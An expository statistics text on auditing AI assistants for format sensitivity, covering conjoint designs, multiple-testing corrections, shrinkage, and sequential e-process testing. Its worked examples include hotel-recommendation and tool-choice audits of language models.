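Experiments that vary many attributes at once and ask for a choice are known as conjoint experiments. Marketing researchers have long used them to learn which features of a product matter to buyers. In 2014 the political scientists Jens Hainmueller, Daniel Hopkins and Teppei Yamamoto proposed summarizing them by the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average effect of changing one attribute while the others vary at random. For price position, it is

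AMCE = Σ w(f) × [share with price first in f − share with price last in f]

where f is one of the 32 settings of the other five dimensions and w(f) is the probability of that setting in the experiment. When coin tosses choose the levels, every weight is 1/32 and the AMCE equals the main effect. An AMCE always compares two levels. With more than two, the auditor has to say which one is the reference. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), which tested models on questions about images, labeling the answer options with capital letters raised accuracy by 6 points and labeling them with numbers raised it by 5, both compared with lowercase letters.

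Because of the weights, the AMCE depends on the experiment as well as on the model. Suppose putting the price first adds 4 points in a list and nothing in a table. With equal numbers of lists and tables, the AMCE is 2 points. It would be 3.6 points if 90% of the formats were lists and 0.4 points if 90% were tables, although the assistant would behave identically in all three cases. An auditor who knows how often the assistant uses each layout can assign layouts at those rates, or collect equal numbers and reweight them afterwards. For a 90/10 split, reweighting makes the standard error about 28% larger.

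A small AMCE therefore doesn't establish that a dimension has no influence. In *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, Ham, Imai and Janson (2022) criticize researchers who draw that conclusion from a narrow interval around zero. They re-analyzed an experiment in which 1,583 American adults each chose between ten pairs of hypothetical candidates. The original researchers found no significant AMCE for gender in congressional races and concluded that discrimination was limited to presidential ones. Ham and colleagues found that gender did affect choices in those congressional races.

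They used a conditional randomization test, which asks whether an attribute matters in any way at all. Applied to price position, it would work as follows:

1. Choose a statistic that measures how much price position helps to predict the choices. It can come from a machine-learning model that searches for interactions.
2. Keep the choices and the other five dimensions as they are, and assign price positions again at random.
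3. Recalculate the statistic, and repeat many times.
4. The P value is the share of statistics, counting the real one, that are at least as large as the real one.

The P value is valid at any sample size and requires no assumptions about how the dimensions combine. But the test addresses only exact invariance, so a significant result shows that price position matters somewhere, not where or by how much.

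With human participants, the number of attributes shown can change the effects. Fu and Li (2025), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, argue that people have limited attention, so an experiment that shows only a few attributes exaggerates the influence of each. In both existing conjoint experiments and new ones they ran, effects shrank or even reversed as the number of attributes grew. This is less of a problem for the factorial design, because varying the item order, layout and price position adds nothing to read. A screen has all three whether or not the auditor varies them. But the finding does count against testing people on a stripped-down screen, where the position of the price may be more noticeable than in a real shop.

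### An audit of hotel recommendations

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) used a conjoint experiment to audit AI travel assistants. Each assistant read short descriptions of five fictional hotels and recommended one. The researchers independently randomized seven attributes, including guest rating, price, number of reviews and eco-certification, as well as the hotels' order in the list. Most of these attributes are facts about the hotel, so list position is the format dimension of interest in the main experiment.

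The audit combined three types of traveler with nine wordings of the request. Each of the 27 combinations had 112 choice sets, or 3,024 per model, and the researchers planned to give all twelve models the same sets. Before collecting data, they simulated the experiment to find its minimum detectable effects. These ranged from 1.8 to 2.9 points for the main effects and were largest for list position. The minimum detectable effect for the interaction between rating and number of reviews was 5.4 points, more than twice that for either attribute alone.

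If a model chose at random among the five hotels, it would recommend each one 20% of the time, so these effects start from a much lower base than in the kettle audit. Averaged over the models, a rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 raised a hotel's chance of being recommended by 31.6 percentage points, and a price of $249 instead of $129 lowered it by 30.0 points. Compared with the first hotel in the list, the second was 2.1 points less likely to be recommended and the fifth was 3.7 points less likely. Being listed first raised a hotel's chance about as much as cutting its price by $12 a night.

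Most models were nearly indifferent to position, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favored the first hotel by about 26 points. Averaged over twelve models, that adds 2.2 points, which is most of the 2.9-point average advantage of first place over the four lower positions. For a single model, the 95% interval for the difference between two positions extends about 2 points either way, so the nearly indifferent models could still have small position effects.

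Pooling the twelve models gives only about as much precision as four independent models would, since the pooled intervals are about half as wide as the simulation implies for one model. The models were given the same choice sets and often made the same choices. Baig and colleagues correctly allowed for this by clustering the standard errors by choice set.

The researchers specified twelve hypotheses in advance and applied Holm's correction, which limits the chance of any false positive among them. Ten were supported. One of the other two was that a hotel would benefit from a line saying management responds to reviews. The estimated effect was 0.1 points, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.7, and an equivalence test with a margin of 1.5 points showed that the average effect was negligible. The other was an interaction between the number of reviews and how recent they were. It was not significant,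 but the audit had little power to detect small interactions, and the researchers did not test it for equivalence. The correction did not cover list position, which was not among the twelve hypotheses.

### Whether format "barely matters"

Baig and colleagues also ran smaller arms that changed the presentation of the same hotels, and concluded that "presentation format barely matters". The table shows the three arms most relevant to this claim.

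| Change from the main experiment | Choice sets per model | Largest reported shift in an attribute's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels appear as web-search snippets instead of cards | 297 | 1.3 points |
| Model gives its reason before its choice | 189 | 0.8 points |
| Lines on each card appear in reverse order | 189 | None reported |

The shifts are interactions between format and hotel attributes. All five hotels in a choice set have the same format and exactly one is recommended, so switching from cards to snippets can't change the average hotel's chance of being recommended. It can only change how much weight the model gives to the rating, the price and other attributes. The claim that format barely matters is therefore about differences of differences, which need the most data to estimate, and it rests on a tenth or less of the choice sets in the main experiment.

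Baig and colleagues report no confidence intervals or equivalence tests for these shifts, but the intervals can be roughly estimated from the main experiment, where the pooled interval for the effect of management responses is ±0.6 points. An arm with 189 choice sets is a sixteenth the size of the pooled sample, so its interval would be four times as wide, or about ±2.5 points. For an arm with 297 choice sets, it would be about ±2 points.

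Reusing the same choice sets probably made the comparisons more precise than independent samples would have. When a model sees the same five hotels as a card and as a snippet, its general preferences cancel out, as they do for paired kettles. The small size of the reported shifts supports this, because with independent samples, chance alone would usually have moved at least one of the ten estimated attribute effects by more than 0.8 points.

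The precision gained from pairing depends on the flip rate, which the audit doesn't report. Suppose 10% of recommendations changed between cards and snippets. The standard error of a pooled shift would then be roughly 0.3 to 0.5 points, depending on how often the models changed in the same way. The largest shift was 1.3 points, and the upper end of its 95% interval would be between 1.9 and 2.3 points. The largest of ten estimates tends to be too high, so the true shift may well be smaller than 1.3 points. But the data would not establish that it was below 1.5 points, the margin the researchers used for management responses.

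A flip rate would have been easy to interpret here. In a separate arm, the researchers gave each model the same choice sets five times, and most models, including Claude Fable 5, made the same choice every time. For those models, nearly any change in recommendation between a card and a snippet would have been due to the format.

The pooled shifts could also hide a sensitive model, as the pooled position effect did. Eleven models took part in the format arms. If one model's weight on price shifted by 14 points and the other ten didn't change, the pooled shift would be 1.3 points. The reported figures are consistent with format having little effect on any model, but they don't rule out a large effect on one.

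Das and colleagues make a similar claim on much weaker evidence when they say that color had no practical effect on the choice of infographic. Red and blue differed by 1 point, but the study had only 65 participants, and its standard errors did not account for each participant making about 12 choices. Applying their own estimate of the correction gives a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −6 to +8 points.

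The hotel audit used a factorial design for the attributes but changed its presentation formats one at a time. Randomizing the formats within the main experiment too would have required no additional requests and given each format comparison 1,512 choice sets per level. For a single model and a two-level attribute such as eco-certification, the standard error of a shift would have been about 1.3 points. The separate arms match that precision only if no more than about 16% of recommendations change between cards and snippets, or 10% when the model gives its reason first. A factorial design would also have tested combinations that the separate arms did not, such as snippets with the reason first.

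## Correcting for many tests

The factorial version of the kettle audit runs at least six tests, one for each format dimension. If the assistant has no format effects, six independent tests at the 5% level have a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁶), as mentioned earlier. Adding the 15 two-way interactions makes 21 tests and raises the chance to 66%.

The tests are close to independent in a balanced factorial design, but not in the seven-arm design, where an unusually high choice share in the baseline arm makes all six effects look negative. This dependence lowers the probability of at least one false positive to about 21%, but false positives more often occur together.

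Corrections limit one of two error rates. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the effects declared real. This share counts as zero when no effects are declared real.

### Four corrections applied to the kettle audit

Suppose the audit collects 9,810 choices per level and gets the results below. The last three columns give the cut-offs for the methods explained underneath.

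| Format dimension | Size of estimate | P value | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preselected default | 2.1 points | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0034 |
| Item order | 1.8 points | 0.011 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | 0.0068 |
| Gain or loss wording | 1.7 points | 0.019 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.0102 |
| Price position | 1.5 points | 0.041 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 | 0.0136 |
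| List or table | 0.8 points | 0.24 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 | 0.0170 |
| Question order | 0.4 points | 0.61 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0204 |

Without correction, the auditor declares four effects significant. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With six tests, the cut-off for every dimension is 0.05/6, or 0.0083, and only the default passes.

Holm's method relaxes the cut-off as it goes:

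1. Sort the P values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on.
3. Stop at the first P value above its cut-off, and declare only the effects before it.

The default meets its cut-off, but item order misses its own by 0.001, so only one effect is significant under the Holm method too. Researchers often report Holm-adjusted P values, which they can compare directly with 0.05. For item order, the adjusted value is 5 × 0.011 = 0.055.

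The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate and works from the other end:

1. Sort the P values and multiply each one's rank by 0.05/6 to get its cut-off.
2. Start with the largest P value and move down until one is at or below its cut-off.
3. Declare that effect and every effect with a smaller P value.

Question order, layout and price position all miss. Gain or loss wording passes, because 0.019 is below 0.025, so the procedure declares three effects.

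The Benjamini–Yekutieli version follows the same steps but divides every cut-off by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/6, which is 2.45. No P value passes, and the procedure is even stricter here than Bonferroni.

### Guarantees when tests are related

Bonferroni keeps the familywise error rate at or below 5% however the tests are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. Holm gives the same guarantee. Suppose k of the six dimensions have no effect. When Holm reaches the first of them, at least k tests remain, so the cut-off is at most 0.05/k. The chance that any of the k P values falls that low is at most 5%. Every result that is significant under Bonferroni is also significant under Holm, and sometimes others are too, so there is little reason to use plain Bonferroni except simplicity.

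The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee is narrower. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, proved that it holds for independent tests and for a form of positive dependence, in which a high value of one test statistic never makes high values of the others less likely. They also proved that it holds under any other dependence if the target rate is divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. Without that division, the false discovery rate for six tests with a 5% target can't exceed 2.45 × 5%, or about 12%.

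The tests in a balanced factorial audit are close enough to independent for the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The procedure is less certain to work for the seven-arm design, because those tests are correlated and two-sided. Statisticians long conjectured that, for two-sided tests of normally distributed estimates, it kept the false discovery rate (FDR) at or below its nominal level whatever the correlations. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026) disproved this, and *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) studied how far the rate can exceed that level. An auditor who needs a guarantee for the seven-arm design can use Holm or the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli version. Methods based on e-values, a measure of evidence covered in the next section, also allow any dependence.

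Even a valid false discovery rate is an average over many audits. *Testing Multiple Hypotheses*, notes from MIT's mathematics department, gives an extreme case in which every test is the same test and no effect exists. The false discovery rate is then exactly 5%, but whenever one test is significant, all of them are, and every finding is false.

The choice between the two error rates depends on the consequences of a false positive. If each declared effect leads to a public accusation or an expensive redesign, the auditor should control the familywise rate. If the audit only selects dimensions for a follow-up experiment, a few false positives are acceptable. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that factorial screening experiments in industry may even justify a false discovery rate above 5%.

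### The price in sample size

A stricter cut-off requires a larger sample. With the Bonferroni cut-off for six tests, 2.64 replaces 1.96 in the sample-size formula, and the multiplier rises from 2.80 to 3.48. The required sample therefore grows by a factor of (3.48/2.80)², or about 1.5. The table gives the figures for detecting a 2-point main effect.

| Tests | Cut-off | Choices per level for 80% power | Increase | Power with 9,810 per level |
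|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 9,810 | None | 80% |
| 6 | 0.0083 | 15,100 | 1.5 times | 56% |
| 21 | 0.0024 | 18,800 | 1.9 times | 41% |
| 369 | 0.00014 | 27,100 | 2.8 times | 16% |

The last row has as many tests as Agrawal and Mamidi's main analysis of AI judges. Costs rise slowly with the number of tests, so an auditor who plans for the correction can afford many. For six tests, the correction adds about $14,000 to the human version of the audit at the university rates above, but only about $13 to the paired audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the auditor instead applies the correction to a sample planned for one test, the audit loses much of its power and is more likely to certify a system wrongly.

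These sample sizes are also large enough for Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg, since any effect that is significant under Bonferroni is also significant under both. But the 80% power applies to each test separately. If all six dimensions had 2-point effects and the tests were independent, each with 80% power, only 26% of audits would detect all six effects.

### Which tests belong together

Every correction depends on the family, the set of tests it covers. In the kettle example, an auditor could split the six dimensions into a product listing family (item order, wording and price position) and an interface family (default, layout and question order). Holm's cut-offs for three tests are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The three listing effects, with P values of 0.011, 0.019 and 0.041, all pass, and so does the default. The auditor now declares four effects, as many as with no correction. Each family has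 a 5% error rate, but the probability of a false positive somewhere in the audit can be almost 10%.

The choice of family also mattered in a dispute over lead exposure. A 1979 study compared children with higher and lower levels of lead in their teeth on 35 outcomes, in three families: teachers' ratings, intelligence scores, and tests of language and reaction time. Benjamini and Yekutieli re-analyzed its P values. Using a familywise method related to Holm's, they found six effects when they treated each family separately, but only two when they treated all 35 outcomes together. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, they found nine either way. This procedure is less sensitive to the choice of family because its cut-offs rise with the number of effects found, but when a family with few real effects grows, it can still stop detecting them.

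The family should match the claim the auditor wants to make. A report that lists which of the six dimensions affect one assistant needs a family of six tests. If the auditor tests twelve assistants and announces that at least one of them is sensitive to format, a false positive in any of the 72 tests could make the announcement wrong, so the family has 72 members. A separate verdict on each assistant can use twelve families of six, but readers should then expect some false positives across the whole set. Reasonable auditors can choose different families. Choosing before seeing the results matters most, because the split into twelve families would be easy to justify afterwards.

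For the kettle audit, a sensible plan is to apply the Holm correction to the six main effects and treat the interactions as exploratory. The auditor should still report all six estimates with their intervals, including those that aren't significant after correction.

### Fixed orders and overall tests

An auditor with strong expectations about which dimensions have effects can avoid dividing the significance level by listing the dimensions in a fixed order before collecting data. The auditor then tests each one at the full 5% and stops at the first non-significant result. The familywise error rate stays at 5% because a false positive can occur only if the first dimension in the list that has no effect tests significant. Following the order of the table above, the auditor declares four effects. If question order comes first, the auditor declares none, because the p-value of 0.61 for question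 order ends the sequence at the first test.

The method therefore suits dimensions such as defaults, where earlier research predicts a large effect. It is a poor choice when the auditor is looking for unexpected effects. Clinical trials have a similar problem when they designate a few primary outcomes and give the rest less weight. Benjamini and Yekutieli observe that the advertised benefits of a treatment often come mostly from the secondary outcomes.

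Another approach starts with one overall test of whether any dimension has an effect. Dividing each kettle estimate by its standard error, squaring the results and adding them gives 26.1, with a P value of about 0.0002. This is much stronger evidence than any single dimension provides, because the test combines several moderate effects. But it shows only that at least one dimension has some effect.

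Running uncorrected specific tests only after a significant overall test can still produce too many false positives. If the default has a 27-point effect and the other five dimensions have none, the overall test will almost always be significant, and the tests of those five dimensions will produce at least one false positive in 23% of audits. Closed testing is stricter. It declares an effect for a dimension only if the overall test is significant for every set of dimensions that includes that dimension. For the kettles, it declares effects for the default and item order, one more than Holm's method does. This gain comes from assuming that the estimates are independent.

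### Shrinking the estimates

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, object to the whole approach. They argue that effects in social science are almost never exactly zero, so false positives hardly ever occur. They worry more about errors in an effect's sign or magnitude, and a correction that only widens intervals leaves exaggerated estimates unchanged.

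An alternative is a hierarchical model, which treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates how widely they vary. The model pulls the estimates strongly toward their average when they differ by little more than chance would produce, and leaves them nearly unchanged when they differ by much more.

They tested this on simulated data from a study of test coaching in eight schools. The true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, while the standard errors of the estimates ranged from 9 to 18. In each of 1,000 simulations, they compared every pair of schools. Uncorrected classical tests found at least one significant difference in 47% of simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. The hierarchical model found at least one in 5% of simulations, and 89% had the right sign. When the true effects varied twice as much, 96% of the hierarchical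 model's significant differences had the right sign, compared with 86% for the classical tests, but the model found only a quarter as many.

In a format audit, it makes more sense to shrink toward zero than toward the average, because the sign of an effect depends on which level the auditor happens to list first. The calculation is

shrunken estimate = estimate × σ²/(σ² + SE²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the true effects and SE is the standard error. In the kettle example SE is 0.71 points, and the spread of the estimates implies that σ is about 1.3 points. Every estimate then shrinks by 23%. The default's effect falls from 2.1 to 1.6 points, and three of the six 95% intervals exclude zero, for the same three dimensions that Benjamini–Hochberg declares. These intervals are slightly too narrow because six estimates give only a rough idea of σ.

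*Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) also recommends shrinkage because it adjusts effect sizes as well as P values, but acknowledges that shrinkage may reduce power. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022), however, says it is still unclear how to treat multiple Bayesian comparisons.

The model also assumes that nobody could say in advance which effects will be larger. Defaults clearly violate this assumption. If the default's estimate were 27 points instead of 2.1, σ would rise to about 11 points and the other five estimates would shrink by less than 1%. Item order, wording and price position would all stay significant, as if there were no correction. The auditor would have to model the default separately or use a distribution that allows for occasional very large effects. Gelman and colleagues agree that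 the model should include such prior knowledge and that including it can be difficult.

Their premise is also weaker for software than for people, since some changes can have exactly zero effect on an AI model. They accept that classical corrections can be reasonable where true effects are close to zero. Their example is a claim that attractive parents have more daughters, which rested on one of about 20 comparisons the data allowed. A hierarchical model also doesn't guarantee a fixed familywise error rate, which a regulator may require.

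### The re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic

Correction can change the conclusions of a well-known study. GSM-Symbolic, a 2025 benchmark, contains 50 variants of each of 100 grade-school math problems, with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the variants, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning ability.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of these models, all small or mid-sized and now old. They used a mixed model to account for the clustering of variants by problem. Without correction, the drop in accuracy was significant for eight models. After Holm's correction across all 20, it was significant only for Microsoft's phi-2, whose accuracy fell by 20 points. Accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points for the other seven, and the correction raised their P values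 from 0.01–0.05 to 0.25–0.59.

Długosz and colleagues then retested the eight models with four other prompt formats. Two used reworded example solutions, and two asked for Python code. For five models, the drop was not significant in any of the four formats. Of the 32 new tests, four were significant without correction and two after Holm's correction within each format.

This suggests that the apparent effect of rewording a problem depends on the format of the prompt around it, but the evidence is weaker than the count implies. The researchers retested only models with significant results, whose drops were more likely to be overestimates. Some would probably have lost significance even if the researchers had kept the original format and changed only the problems. They also didn't test whether the drop differed between formats. Google's gemma-2-9b dropped 7.9 points in the original format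 (P = 0.024) and 5.5 points in one of the reworded formats (P = 0.11), so the result lost significance even though the estimate changed little.

The test also had limited power because it used only 100 original problems. The reported P values imply standard errors of 3 to 4 points for the seven models, so the minimum detectable effects were roughly 9 to 11 points before correction. A result that is not significant after Holm's correction is therefore poor evidence that a model's accuracy did not fall.

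The appropriate family of tests also depends on the question. Holm's correction across 20 models helps identify which models are affected. The original claim was about models in general, and accuracy fell for 19 of the 20, by an average of 5.3 points. One pooled test would address that claim better than 20 separate ones, although it would have to account for all the models answering the same problems. Even a significant pooled drop would not prove poor reasoning, because the variants contained larger numbers than the originals. After adjusting for this, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

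### Praise in tool descriptions

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) used corrections and power calculations together. AI agents often choose software tools from a directory where providers describe their own products. Wang tested whether empty praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", affects the choice. In each trial, one of two small OpenAI models received a request and two tool listings and had to pick one of the tools. Wang ran every trial in both listing orders and tested four kinds of praise, separately and all together ("stacked").

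Before collecting data, Wang specified hypotheses about whether praise attracts choices when the tools are equivalent, when the praised tool can't do the job, and when it asks for unnecessary access to personal data. Wang tested each hypothesis five times, once for each kind of praise and once for the stack, and applied Holm's correction across those five tests. Beside each estimate, Wang reported a minimum detectable effect of 2.8 standard errors. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4-nano when the tools were equivalent, across 11 kinds of task.

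| Praise | Effect on choice share | 95% interval | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlatives | +31.2 points | +25.0 to +37.5 | 9.0 points |
| Popularity with users | +17.8 points | +11.8 to +23.7 | 8.5 points |
| Expert endorsement | +6.6 points | +0.1 to +13.0 | 9.0 points |
| Promised outcomes | +5.9 points | +0.2 to +11.7 | 8.3 points |
| All four together | +43.7 points | +38.7 to +48.8 | 7.3 points |

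All five intervals exclude zero, but they are not corrected for multiple tests. After Holm's correction, the effects of expert endorsement and promised outcomes both have a P value of 0.086. The other three effects are more than five standard errors from zero and would remain significant after correction for any reasonable family of tests. The results are provisional because independent raters had not yet checked that the praise contained no factual claims.

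Wang also set aside three kinds of task and tested them only once, after finalizing the analysis. On these tasks, stacked praise still raised the praised tool's share by 35 points for GPT-5.4-nano and 31 for GPT-5.4-mini. None of the four kinds of praise had a significant effect on its own after correction, but the minimum detectable effects were 16 to 26 points, so Wang rightly gives these null results little weight. For superlatives, the estimate for GPT-5.4-nano was 17 points, with an interval from 2 to 33.

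The printed minimum detectable effects are too small for the corrected tests, because the multiplier of 2.8 assumes an uncorrected 5% level. Once the result for stacked praise is significant, Holm's method compares the next P value with 0.05/4, which requires a multiplier of about 3.3. This raises the minimum detectable effect for superlatives on the three reserved tasks from 22 to about 26 points.

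A minimum detectable effect of zero can also be misleading. GPT-5.4-mini never chose the tool that asked for unnecessary data, with or without praise. The study calculated standard errors by resampling the observed trials, which always gives zero when the outcomes are identical. Wang marks these cases as ceilings and warns that their zero-width intervals don't reflect the uncertainty.

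## Checking results as the data arrive

The calculations so far assume that the auditor fixes the sample size in advance and analyzes the data once, at the end. That can waste money. If the preselected default moves the choice share by 27 points, about 100 choices will usually reveal it, but in the human version of the kettle audit the auditor still pays for 19,620. Ordinary P values aren't valid if the auditor watches the results come in and stops once the answer looks clear, but several other methods allow this.

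### Why repeated looks inflate false positives

Suppose price position has no effect, but an auditor tests for one halfway through the audit and again at the end, and reports an effect if either test is significant. Having two chances of a false positive raises the error rate from 5% to 8.3%. The rate doesn't quite double because the second test reuses the data from the first. The table shows the error rate for more tests at equal intervals.

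| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

The false positive rate keeps climbing because an estimate divided by its standard error fluctuates as data accumulate and eventually passes 1.96 by chance. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that an auditor with unlimited data who stops at the first P value below 5% can reach a false positive rate of 100%. It also examines a more cautious rule, under which the experimenter stops only if the result is significant and a sample-size calculator, given the observed effect, confirms that the sample is large enough. With 10,000 observations, this rule still more than doubled the false positive rate.

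In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) simulated experiments in which no attribute affected any choice. They tested one attribute after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, and about 35% of the experiments produced a false positive. When they extended the simulation to 100 million respondents, the rate passed 90%.

### Wald's sequential test

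The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s. It compares two specific hypotheses after every observation, and manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War.

In the paired kettle audit, with a flip rate of 10%, a 2-point effect means that 6 in 100 product pairs flip toward the reference product and 4 in 100 flip away, so 60% of flips go toward it. If price position has no average effect, the split is 50/50. A flip toward the reference product is therefore 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as probable under a 2-point effect as under no average effect, and a flip away is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as probable. The auditor starts at 1 and multiplies by 1.2 after each flip toward the reference product and by 0.8 after each flip away, ignoring pairs that don't flip, as in McNemar's test.

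Wald's test stops when the ratio falls below β/(1 − α) or rises above (1 − β)/α, where α is the false positive rate and β the false negative rate. For rates of 5% and 20%, these limits are 0.21 and 16. The test then takes about 100 flips on average if the true split is 60/40 and about 70 if it is even. A one-sided test with a fixed sample size needs about 150.

The drawback is that nobody knows in advance when the test will end. With the limits above and a 55/45 split, it takes about 120 flips on average, but a few audits will run several times longer, which is awkward for anyone with a fixed budget. According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, this uncertainty may be why the method never became common in medicine, since a trial could continue indefinitely if the true effect lay between the two hypotheses, but that overstates the danger.

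### Planned interim analyses

Medical researchers mostly use group-sequential designs, which have a maximum sample size and a few planned looks. Each look has a stricter cut-off than 1.96, so the overall false positive rate stays at 5%. Stuart Pocock's version uses nearly the same cut-off every time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's version starts with a very strict cut-off and ends with one close to 1.96.

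The protocol of a trial of chloroquine and other drugs, *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, uses Pocock cut-offs to look for harm and O'Brien–Fleming cut-offs to look for benefit.

| Share of the data collected | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming type |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.37 | 4.33 |
| 50% | 2.37 | 2.96 |
| 75% | 2.36 | 2.36 |

Pocock cut-offs make it easier to stop early, which suits safety monitoring. O'Brien–Fleming cut-offs require only a slightly larger sample than a single final test. For example, *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, a trial protocol, plans three looks at the data with significance thresholds of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37%, and needs 560 patients instead of 546 to keep 90% power.

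With the same three levels, the maximum size of the paired kettle audit would rise from 1,960 product pairs to about 2,010. If the true effect were 2 points, about 6% of audits would stop at the first look, and nearly half would have stopped by the second. The average audit would use about 1,650 pairs.

These designs originally required researchers to fix the number and timing of the looks. Gordon Lan and David DeMets relaxed this in 1983 with alpha spending. The auditor decides beforehand how much of the 5% to have spent by the time a given share of the data is in. The cut-off for each look follows from the amount newly spent and the correlation with earlier looks. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that this allows a flexible schedule. An auditor who misses a planned look can take it later, provided the results don't influence the timing.

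### E-processes

With an e-process, the auditor needs no schedule and can look after every observation, stop for any reason and resume later. The simplest example is Wald's ratio without the lower limit. The auditor updates the ratio in the same way after each flip and rejects the hypothesis of no effect if it ever reaches 20.

The total behaves like a gambler's wealth. If flips are equally likely to go either way, the average multiplier is (1.2 + 0.8)/2 = 1, so the game is fair and no strategy for leaving it makes money on average. Suppose a fraction p of gamblers reach 20 and then leave. Their winnings alone contribute at least 20p to the average, which cannot exceed 1, so p is at most 1/20. This is Ville's inequality:

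P(E ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

where E is the e-process. Formally, an e-process is a nonnegative running total whose average is at most 1 at any stopping time when the null hypothesis is true. Its value at one stopping time is an e-value. van Meer and Koning (2025), in *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests*, put the inequality in gambling terms: in a sequence of fair bets, the chance of ever doubling one's money is at most one half.

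If 60% of flips go toward the reference product, the logarithm of the total grows on average by

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = 0.020

per flip. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so rejection takes about 3.0/0.020, or 150 flips. At a 10% flip rate, that is about 1,500 product pairs.

This version detects effects in only one direction. The auditor can also run a mirrored process with the two multipliers swapped, but rejecting when either process reaches 20 allows a false positive rate of up to 10%. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), an audit of whether AI models understand financial charts, runs such a pair of processes and states the doubled rate. Keeping the rate at 5% requires a threshold of 40, which raises the average to about 185 flips, or 1,850 pairs. By 1,960 pairs, the two-sided version detects a 2-point effect about 65% of the time, compared with 80% for a single McNemar test on the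 same number of pairs.

The total usually overshoots its threshold, so the actual false positive rate is a little below the nominal one. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that tests based on e-values often leave some of the permitted error unused. It also proves that two-stage adaptive trial designs are equivalent to multiplying two e-values.

The multipliers determine which effects the auditor can find. With a 1-point effect, only 55% of flips go toward the reference product. Multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 then give almost exactly zero growth, and the audit may never end. With multipliers of 1.1 and 0.9, the auditor would detect the effect in about 600 flips. An auditor who doesn't know the effect size can adjust the bets along the way, as *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* does, provided each bet depends only on earlier results.

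Each bet must also be fair given all earlier results. This condition fails if all the pairs share one description template that happens to favor the reference product, because early flips then predict later ones. To generalize across wordings, the auditor has to combine all the flips for each wording into a single bet.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives the auditor an interval for the effect at each sample size and, like an e-process, remains valid however often the auditor checks the results. Over many repetitions of an audit, at least 95% of these sequences contain the true effect at every sample size. The auditor constructs one by running an e-process for each possible effect size and keeping the sizes whose processes are still below 20.

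These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. With the formula that Molitor and colleagues use, the interval at the planned sample size extends about 3.03 standard errors either way, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. In the paired kettle audit, that is ±2.2 percentage points after 1,960 pairs instead of ±1.4. Matching the ordinary interval's width would take about 2.4 times as many pairs. The formula has a tuning parameter that makes the intervals narrowest near a chosen sample size, and the auditor must set it before looking at any data.

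Bayesian methods offer another way to monitor results. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies them to language model evaluations, which stop once the estimate is precise enough. It argues that Bayesian conclusions don't depend on the stopping rule because they use only the data and the prior. That is correct on Bayesian terms, but this property doesn't limit how often an auditor who stops at a favorable moment will report an effect that isn't there. The paper also warns that stopping decisions may be invalid if the model changes during the evaluation or if earlier answers influence which questions come next. *CELEUS* (2026) addresses the problem of earlier answers influencing later questions by using e-processes for evaluations that select the most informative items.

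### Savings in conjoint experiments

Molitor and colleagues extended these tools to conjoint experiments, including estimates of the AMCE, which is the average effect of one attribute while the others vary. The analyst fits the usual regression, accounts for each respondent making several choices, and converts the resulting test statistic into an e-process.

The simulations covered effects from 2 to 12 points and samples of 3,000 to 18,000 choices. With moderate effects and samples, experiments often had at least a 50% chance of stopping early, and the average sample was often more than 25% smaller than planned. The reduction was smaller when effects were small or attributes had many levels. In the design with six levels, even 18,000 choices give a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a 2-point effect is only about 2.2 standard errors from zero, and most such experiments would run to the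 end.

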